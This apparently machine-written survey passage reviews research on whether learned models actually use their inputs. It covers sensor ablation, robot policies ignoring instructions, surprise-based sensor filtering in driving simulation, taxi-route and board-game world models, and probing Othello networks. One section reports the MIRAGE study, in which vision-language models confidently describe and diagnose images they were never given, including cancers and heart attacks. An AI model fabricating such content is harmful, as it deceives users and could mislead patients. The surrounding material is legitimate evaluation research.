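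Suppose the road ahead is blocked half the time, and the camera and lidar always detect this correctly when they work. One predictor uses whichever sensor is working and guesses if the two disagree. Another uses only the camera. Neither makes any errors when both sensors work, so removing a sensor adds a loss equal to the error rate after removal.

| Predictor | Replacement | Camera removed | Lidar removed | Both removed |
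|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses either sensor | "Missing" marker | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Uses either sensor | Another example | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reads only the camera | Marker or another example | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads only the camera | Conditional draw | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the top row, removing either sensor alone does not affect the predictor's performance, but removing both lowers it to chance. A tester who removed the sensors one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

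When the replacement comes from another example, the same predictor has an error rate of 25%, because the two sensors now disagree half the time and it guesses right in half of those cases. The bottom row is the most misleading. A conditional draw fills in the camera's value from the lidar, so the camera-only predictor appears to work without its camera, when it would actually fail. Conditional draws measure whether a channel carries information that the others don't, not whether the model uses that channel.

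A fairer summary for the top row averages each sensor's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing a sensor first loses no points and removing it last loses 50, so each sensor is credited with 25. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) tested 80 combinations of a method for removing inputs and a method for summarising the effect, including the Shapley value.

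The two predictors also show that reliance on an input can differ between models for the same task. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) recommends studying the whole set of models whose loss is within some margin of a reference model's. In this example, reliance on the camera within that set ranges from none to total.

A robot arm can have overlapping sensors, such as a fixed camera and a camera on its wrist. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. When black frames replaced the fixed camera's view but the wrist camera still worked, three policies succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero.

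Fei and colleagues also tested two versions of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, one with a fixed camera and a wrist camera and one with only the fixed camera. In ordinary conditions, the two-camera version succeeded 97.1% of the time and the one-camera version 95.3%, so the wrist camera seems to add less than two points. When the researchers changed the fixed camera's viewpoint, success fell to 59.7% with both cameras and 16.8% with only the fixed one. A channel that looks redundant in ordinary conditions can matter a great deal when conditions change, which is also the reason for adding sensors to detect when a camera's images are misleading.

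### Failing sensors in simulated driving

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (CVPR Findings, 2026), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues corrupted the inputs of driving agents in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The agents used DreamerV3, which learns a predictor and then trains a driving policy on its forecasts. They had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road.

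The CARLA driving simulator supplied seven input channels: lidar, a forward camera, a collision detector and four top-down views. The researchers corrupted up to five at a time with random noise, glare that whitened the frame, jumps in brightness or stale frames. The agents received no warning.

An agent with ordinary training did worst, and its score often fell to around zero or below as failures accumulated. An agent trained with random noise handled moderate noise better, but still got noticeably worse as failures intensified. Another agent, trained with randomly masked channels, could not decide which ones to mask when driving and remained sensitive to glare and stale frames.

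The researchers' own agent did have such a means. At every step, DreamerV3 forecasts the next latent state from its summary $h_t$ of the past, and then revises that forecast once the new observation $x_t$ arrives. The size of the revision is the model's surprise,

$$D_{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

and the noisier the input, the larger it was. The agent looks for the combination of channels that gives the least surprise and drops the rest. It too has to train with channels missing at random, since a missing channel would otherwise be surprising in itself. According to the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, this agent kept the highest scores across the driving tasks and lost little even with several failed sensors. Stale frames lowered every agent's score.

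The number of failed sensors is hard to interpret because the four top-down views overlap heavily, and one of them contains everything the others show. Losing only that view may hurt the agent's performance a lot, while losing five other sensors may barely affect it. The simulator draws all four views from its own data about the scene, and no real car has a view like these.

In principle, choosing the least surprising channels could also favour a channel that carries no information, because it never changes the forecast, over one that shows a pedestrian stepping into the road. The method lets users mark some channels as required, which would reduce this risk. In these experiments, though, faults were common and genuinely surprising events were presumably less so, which favours a rule that treats surprise as a sign of a fault.

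The supplement reports failure rates for a situation outside the training data, such as a blocked road. Agents that carried on as usual failed every time. Agents told to do something cautious, such as pulling over, failed 63.29% of the time, and adding the filter cut this to 7.69%. One failure in 13 runs would give that rate, so the sample may be small. Still, the large drop suggests that telling an agent to pull over is of limited use if bad input has already corrupted the latent state.

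Zollicoffer and colleagues also ran a similar filter on Cosmos Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's video predictor, using a clip of a robot arm pouring liquid. With 75% of the input video corrupted, the filter raised the average quality of the predicted video from 0.755 to 0.810 on a scale that combines eight measures of image quality, smoothness and consistency. A predicted video could score higher and still show the wrong amount of liquid in the glass, because none of the eight measures covers that.

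They ran similar tests in Safety Gymnasium, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. They corrupted three overlapping camera views, and the filtered agent again held up best. These driving and navigation results all measure behaviour. People would expect an agent to become less certain about what it can no longer see, but it can get a good score without doing so.

### What a model learns from touch

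Blanking an input channel in a trained model shows whether the model uses that channel, but researchers have to train several versions with different channels to find out what the model could have learned from it.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment in PokeWorld, a simulated flat arena in which a robot finger pushes a round object. The objects all look the same but differ in mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$. A gliding object's speed falls as $e^{-\gamma t}$, so a camera can detect drag. The contact force is $k d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object. Stiffness mainly affects the height and length of the force peak and hardly changes how the object moves afterwards, so people would expect a model to need touch to learn it.

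Every version had the same training data and architecture and learned to predict its own future latent states. The versions differed in which channels they received and which they also had to predict. Tan and colleagues then tried to recover each property from the latent state with a linear readout. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Receives | Also has to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
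|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Nothing else | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Vision, touch, finger motion | Nothing else | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Vision | Touch, finger motion | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Vision, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Giving the model touch as an input did not improve its stiffness score. Training it to predict touch, without receiving touch as an input, raised the score to 0.43. A separate network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the full set of inputs scored 0.78, so the inputs did contain the information.

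Tan and colleagues attribute this to the models' squared-error loss, which trains them to predict the average outcome. A property helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the next camera images, but it does change the next force peak. When the researchers left the moments of contact out of the touch-prediction loss, the stiffness readout disappeared, as expected under this explanation.

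If blanking a touch channel has no effect, that may only mean that training never rewarded the model for using touch.

A property can be readable from the latent state without affecting the forecasts in the right way. The version with every input and target had a weak readout for drag, yet its predicted glides shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Another version had extra training targets meant to make the properties easier to read. Its latent state gave drag almost perfectly on the same glides, but it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Finding that error requires changing the drag and checking the forecasts.

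The researchers then trained models on recordings from a real robot arm with a force sensor in its wrist. On tasks left out of training, a readout of the current force scored 0.88 when the model received force and had to predict it, but −0.16 when the model received force and had to predict only visual features. A readout from the same network before training scored 0.91, so training the model to predict only visual features had made force unreadable.

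This only partly reproduces the PokeWorld pattern, although Tan and colleagues say that it does reproduce it. In PokeWorld, having to predict touch was enough, but on the real robot, a model that had to predict force without receiving it scored −0.21. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because inferring the momentary force at a robot's wrist from a small grey image is probably harder than inferring a fixed property of an object from several pushes. These models are also small, with about five million parameters.

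### Questions about images that aren't there

Leaving out the image gives a vision-language model a less strange input than a black frame does, because these models often receive text alone. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images they never supplied to leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. A person would point out that there is no X-ray. The models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included instructions typical of AI evaluations.

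The invented findings were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from nonexistent scans, heart traces and skin photographs, 200 times for each kind. In total, the model named diseases more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore be told they have cancer.

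Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images withheld. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This result is less serious than it sounds, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right 50% of the time, which is two thirds of the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time.

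It is fairer to subtract the score expected from guessing. The table does this for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. The adjustment assumes five answer options, which gives a guessing score of 20%.

| Model | With images | Without images | Above-chance accuracy kept | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% | 22.1% |
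| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% | 23.2% |

Two of the models kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy without images, and Gemini 3 Pro kept a quarter. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added. This is not true of their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32 points on MicroVQA without images and gained another 37 with them. The result was similar on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. The counts may come from a separate run.

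The last column gives scores after the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA by 77%, to 240 questions. GPT-5.1 then scored below the guessing rate, but this doesn't prove that it can't use images, because the filter also removes lucky guesses and leaves behind questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. If one of the three models ignored the images and always answered a given question the same way, it would score zero on the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

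The clearest evidence that a model can guess a benchmark's answers without seeing the images comes from a text-only model. Researchers trained one with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a model can infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. This does not show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

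Benchmark designers often look for questions a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check probably misses some of these questions, because GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without saying so. They suspect that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings. The instruction to guess might also just make a model answer more cautiously.

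### Robots without instructions

Researchers have found much the same with written instructions for robot policies. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies that never received an instruction. On 24 simulated household tasks, such a policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that did receive instructions.

They then used the four parts of LIBERO. In three of them, each scene has only one task, so a policy can tell from the picture what to do. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the same scene has several tasks.

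| Part of LIBERO | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The pattern follows from information theory. Let $v$ be what the policy sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The link between instruction and action, once the view is known, can't be larger than the uncertainty about the instruction that the view leaves:

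$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the right-hand side is zero and the instruction adds no information. LIBERO-Goal has ten goals in one scene, so a policy that always completed the same goal would succeed about 10% of the time, very close to the 9.8% that Lian and colleagues found.

The result also depends on how the policies are evaluated. On recordings of real robots, the policy without instructions had an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with them, which suggests that the instructions made little difference. But when Lian and colleagues ran both policies in a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the policy with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time, while the one without them almost never succeeded.

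These experiments show that many tasks don't need an instruction, but not whether a policy that receives instructions uses them. To find that out, testers have to change the instruction given to a trained policy. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and found that it did about as well as before on the Object tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the policy tended to go for the original object.

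Xie and Alanwar ran the most thorough version, with 21,350 episodes of the same policy. They kept the scene fixed and gave the policy an instruction that belonged to another task in that scene. On LIBERO-Goal, it carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. On LIBERO-Object, it did so in at most 1% of episodes and did the scene's usual task in at least 97%. A single policy trained on all the task sets behaved much the same way, following 98% of the swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object. The same network can therefore follow instructions or ignore them, depending on whether the scene already identifies the task.

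Most of the evidence indicates that policies need the instruction for LIBERO-Goal tasks, though the experiments disagree. Fei and colleagues write that blank instructions significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long tasks. But Xie and Alanwar found that the policy carried out the instructed Goal task only 10% to 13% of the time when the instruction was empty or gibberish. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar results for a modified version of another policy, π0, which succeeded on 96.2% of Object tasks but only 5.4% of Goal tasks when every instruction was replaced by a phrase such as "do something".

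Some policies still use an instruction they don't need. Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with π0.5, a newer relative of π0. When they swapped the instruction on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 did the new task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. In this setting, a policy that partly used the instruction completed either task less often than one that ignored it. A person might hesitate in the same position, but would then probably ask or follow the instruction.

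Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy ignore its instructions. They trained it on LIBERO-Goal with a small coloured square in every image, and the square's colour identified the task, so the policy didn't need the instruction. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The researchers think the original model could already use instructions, so it had little to gain from learning to read the square. When two channels carry the same information, which one a model uses may depend on which it learned to use first.

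### Why an answer may not change

A model may give the same answer after a tester removes an input channel for at least three reasons. The question may be guessable from what remains, in which case a person without the channel would also get it right. The channel may be redundant, so that the model uses it but can get the same fact elsewhere. Or the model may never use the channel and instead rely on a shortcut, something that happened to go with the right answer in training.

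Training a new model without the channel, as Lian and colleagues did, shows whether the questions can be guessed without it. If the new model does as well as the original, removing the channel from the original can't reveal much, and the tester needs questions that only the missing channel can settle. LIBERO-Goal provides such questions for the instruction channel. Having people answer the questions without the channel also shows whether they can be guessed.

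The tester can tell redundancy from a shortcut by putting a conflicting signal in the channel. On LIBERO-Object, success rates with a blank instruction were 97% to 100% for OpenVLA-OFT and 62% to 72% for π0.5. Swapping the instructions showed that OpenVLA-OFT wasn't using the channel at all and that π0.5 was using it to some extent. A swapped instruction is an ordinary sentence, so it avoids most of the problems that blank inputs cause, although its combination with the scene may be new.

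When a model has several sensors, the tester should remove each one alone and then all of them together. In the blocked-road example with "missing" markers, a predictor that can use either sensor stays accurate until both are removed, while one that reads only the camera fails as soon as the camera is removed. Both predictors have a 50% error rate when both sensors are removed, so the tester can't distinguish them from that result alone.

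*Mirage Probes* (2026) tests individual answers by comparing a model's answer to a question about an image with its answer to the same question without the image. Matching answers count as a sign that the model didn't use the image. But the answers may also match because the model did use the image, and it supported the answer that the question's wording suggested.

A picture that contradicts the expected answer avoids this ambiguity. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example by making a banana purple, and asked six vision-language models what colour the object was. The models gave the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time, so they were mostly using the image. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the pictured colour by 4 to 9 percentage points. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photograph, the name had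 a larger relative effect in five of the six models. People would expect that, because a faded photograph is a poor guide to colour and most bananas are yellow.

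## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are fully known

In a street map, a board game or an orbit, the rules determine which turns exist at each corner, which moves are legal on each board and how strongly the sun pulls a planet at each distance. A computer can therefore work out what should happen after a change, and a tester can check thousands of changes without asking anyone to judge the results. When a tester changes something in a video of a kitchen, people have to say what should happen next, and they don't always agree.

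### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and turned each trip into a line of text containing the starting intersection, the destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The models never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them.

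One model learned from the shortest route for each trip, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. On new trips, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. The models' top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

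Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
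| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A person with a street map would find a new route after a detour, but the model trained on shortest routes usually couldn't. Its training trips average about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step should put at least one detour in roughly a third of trips. Almost a third of the model's routes failed, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

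Compared with the shortest-route model, the random-wandering model had 17 times as many parameters and about 40 times as much training text. The simulated-traffic model also had 17 times as many parameters, and 14 times as much text, but it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model. The variety of the routes therefore probably matters more than model size or the amount of training text.

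### When two histories lead to the same state

A driver who knows where she is and where she is going doesn't need to remember how she got there. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, makes this idea precise for any machine with a finite number of states.

Take a travel card that holds up to two rides. R means taking a ride, and F means filling the card back up to two. The card has three states:

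| Rides left | After R | After F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 left | 2 left |
| 1 | 0 left | 2 left |
| 0 | Not allowed | 2 left |

The card starts full, with two rides. The histories R and RRFR both leave one ride, so the same sequences can follow both. The history F leaves two rides, and R leaves one. Either R or F can come next after both, so you can't tell them apart by looking one step ahead, but the card allows RR after F and not after R. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the rules allow the same continuations after both.

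A high rate of legal next steps is weak evidence that a model has learned how its world works. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. A model that always gives each column the same probability contains no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

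The theorem leads to two tests. Let $T(h)$ be the set of continuations that the rules allow after history $h$, and $A(h)$ the set that the model allows. The model allows a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, here 1%. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, so that $T(h_1) = T(h_2)$, and checks whether $A(h_1) = A(h_2)$.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the shortest continuations that separate them, meaning that the rules allow them after $h_1$ but not after $h_2$. For F and R, $B$ contains only RR. Let $B_m$ be the same set according to the model. The test then measures

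$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (A(h_1) \setminus A(h_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (T(h_1) \setminus T(h_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A tester needs both tests. A predictor that always allows R and F passes compression because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. A predictor that counts rides but ignores refills is correct to allow RR after F and not after R. However, it fails compression because it allows another ride after R but none after RRFR.

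Compression and distinction are both perturbation tests. Compression changes the history but not the state, so the forecast should stay the same. Distinction changes the state, so the forecast should change in the way the rules specify.

| Trained on | Location read from latent state | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
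| Simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column gives the accuracy of a linear readout of the current intersection. On their own, these scores would suggest that all three models keep track of where they are. The compression scores are much lower, and testing further ahead reveals the weakness. The random-wandering model scores 1.00 when the test covers only one turn but 0.50 when it covers whole routes.

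A pair of histories fails the compression test if just one of 30 sampled continuations differs, so a score of 0.10 means that 90% of pairs failed, not that 90% of continuations were wrong. The test also counts a turn as ruled out if the model gives it less than a 1% chance. This penalizes models trained on efficient routes, which can reasonably give a legal but pointless turn a probability that low. The test is fairer to the model trained on random wandering, because every legal turn is common in its training data, but that model still failed on half the pairs.

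### The map behind the directions

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that a model's routes imply. They kept the real intersections and traced 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points. Their program drew the real streets that each route followed. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a street, choosing the one that made as much as possible of the remaining route work.

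The random-wandering model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers put a wrong direction into 20% of a set of correct routes, the same share as the model's invalid routes on these trips. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random. The control matches the share of faulty routes but not necessarily the number of errors in each, which may account for part of the difference.

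The drawing shows which streets would have to exist for the routes to work. It doesn't show something stored in the network, and it isn't a very good guide to how the model copes with detours. The same model completed 97% of its trips when half of its turns could be replaced.

The tests also work on general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40, but their table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score very differently.

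### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses with gravity, a force that also governs things other than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions in new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

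In this experiment, the tester changes the question and leaves the scene alone. The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further, to output the force on each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already relied on this force to predict orbits should learn to report it from a few examples. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

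The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

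Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for noisy numbers, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network followed no consistent law than that it followed five strange ones. A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so it might be impossible for any network to infer the force from the orbit alone. To address this, the researchers gave the network two labelled points from each test system, which should fix the masses and leave only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and symbolic regression still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

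In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read a circular orbit back from the network's codes, it came out as four blurred clouds. The network couldn't measure distance accurately, so it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

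They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}) = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|^3},$$

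where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration and $M$ the sun's mass. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided the network computes the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

A linear readout of the two-position network recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. For the 100-position network, the values were about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse. The 100-position network also made better forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting the network with the most accurate forecasts would therefore have favored the one that relied less on force.

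Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the original failure, but their evidence comes from readouts. Rearranging the equation above gives $\mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2 \approx \mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$. Any accurate predictor has to handle these three positions, so a linear readout can recover much of the force even if the network doesn't use it. That may be why the 100-position network still scored 0.9. All their simulations also used the same sun, which makes the law easier to learn.

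A more direct test would be to push the planet suddenly onto a new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions should make wrong predictions until its input includes enough of the new path, while one that computes the force from two positions should recover almost at once. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute the force will work better in unfamiliar situations.

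### Searching for an illegal chess move

Random detours mostly expose common errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for rare ones. They trained 24 chess models on lists of moves. They call a model sound if it never makes an illegal move after a legal sequence, so a single counterexample disproves soundness.

An attacker plays White, always legally, and the model plays Black. The attacker wins if the model makes an illegal move. The strongest attacker chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Others play at random, choose the move the model gives the lowest probability, or choose the legal move it gives the highest. Another attacker decodes the board from the model's latent state and chooses the move that makes this readout least accurate.

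The table shows how often each attacker won against two models that learned only to predict the next move. The researchers started 1,000 games from openings in each model's training data, then gave the model trained on human games 1,000 random openings of 30 moves per player.

| White's method | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite move | 17% | 29% | 35% |
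| Random move | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Model's least likely move | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Mislead the board readout | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Search for an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Even at an error rate of 0.25% per move, only about 16% of 70-move games would contain an illegal move. Small errors adding up therefore can't explain the search's 97% success rate, which means the search found positions that the model handles badly.

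The model trained on human games looked much sounder until the researchers changed the opening. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to play good moves and so keeps returning to familiar kinds of positions. Although pieces move the same way however long a game lasts, many of the 24 models also began to fail suddenly once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

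None of the 24 models was sound. That is a stricter standard than matching people, who also make illegal moves now and then.

The advantage of training on random wandering in the taxi study does not simply carry over to chess. Even with unfamiliar openings, the search succeeded less often against the model trained on human games than against the one trained on random games, though the openings differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

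### Reading a board and then editing it

These tests all change a model's input and observe its output. A researcher can also change the latent state itself. *Emergent World Representations*, by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), describes how to do this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

The researchers trained a model on 20 million random games, given as lists of moves with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings and trained a new model, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

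The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the latent state to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. At best, it misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

An accurate probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A network may carry a fact along from its input, or compute it for some other purpose, without the fact affecting the forecast. The only way to find out is to intervene by changing the fact inside the network and seeing whether the forecast changes.

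To turn a white disc on square E6 black, Li and colleagues left the list of moves alone and adjusted the latent state $x$ step by step until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the old board from information the edit hadn't changed.

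The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board. The researchers compared those moves with the model's top predictions and counted both missing and illegal moves. Over 1,000 edited positions, the model made 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 for predictions that ignored the edit. On 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have learned the moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have computed them from the edited squares.

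In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler way to edit the board. Earlier linear probes, trained to classify discs as black or white, were right only about 75% of the time. The model instead represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe trained on that distinction was right up to 99.6% of the time, and the researchers could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. This worked about as well as the original method, with 0.10 errors on average. So a probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

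Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the model uses a second method. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where it had the complete board. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in these endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, so the shortcut doesn't fully replace the board.

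The tests from the taxi study distinguish the same Othello model, which was trained on random games, from a version trained on tournament games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the tournament model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced move, 97% of the random-game model's games were entirely legal, compared with 5% of the tournament model's. Of the models in that study, the random-game Othello model came closest to having the correct world model.

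A model may still use the board only to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models, gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the models to predict the labels from small sets of examples. They checked whether the models gave the same label to two orders of play that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1 and an untrained one 0.708, so learning the game had not helped. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to report the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

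### Do the chess models use their boards?

Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that most of their chess models use the board a probe can read. Moves that White chose to mislead the probe were often less effective than random moves at forcing an illegal reply. When the misleading moves did force an illegal reply from the model trained on 10 million random games, that reply was legal on the board the probe read only 14% of the time. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves also made little difference to its soundness.

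They also report that changes to the latent state that would improve the board readout are almost unrelated to those that would improve the move prediction. This evidence is weaker than it appears because their probes read the last layer, just before the model outputs a move. A model could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves and no longer use it by the last layer. A better test would be to edit these chess models starting in the middle layers, as in the Othello experiments.

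In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracy of up to 99%, and represented it in very similar ways. This strengthens the case that networks learn a board from lists of moves. Editing each model's internal representation of the board would test whether the model uses it to choose moves.

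### Worlds without a rulebook

The failure rates in these experiments don't transfer to larger predictors, because the purpose-built models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from one narrow kind of data. But the taxi models show that a model can predict next steps almost perfectly and still treat states very inconsistently, and this possibility isn't specific to Manhattan.

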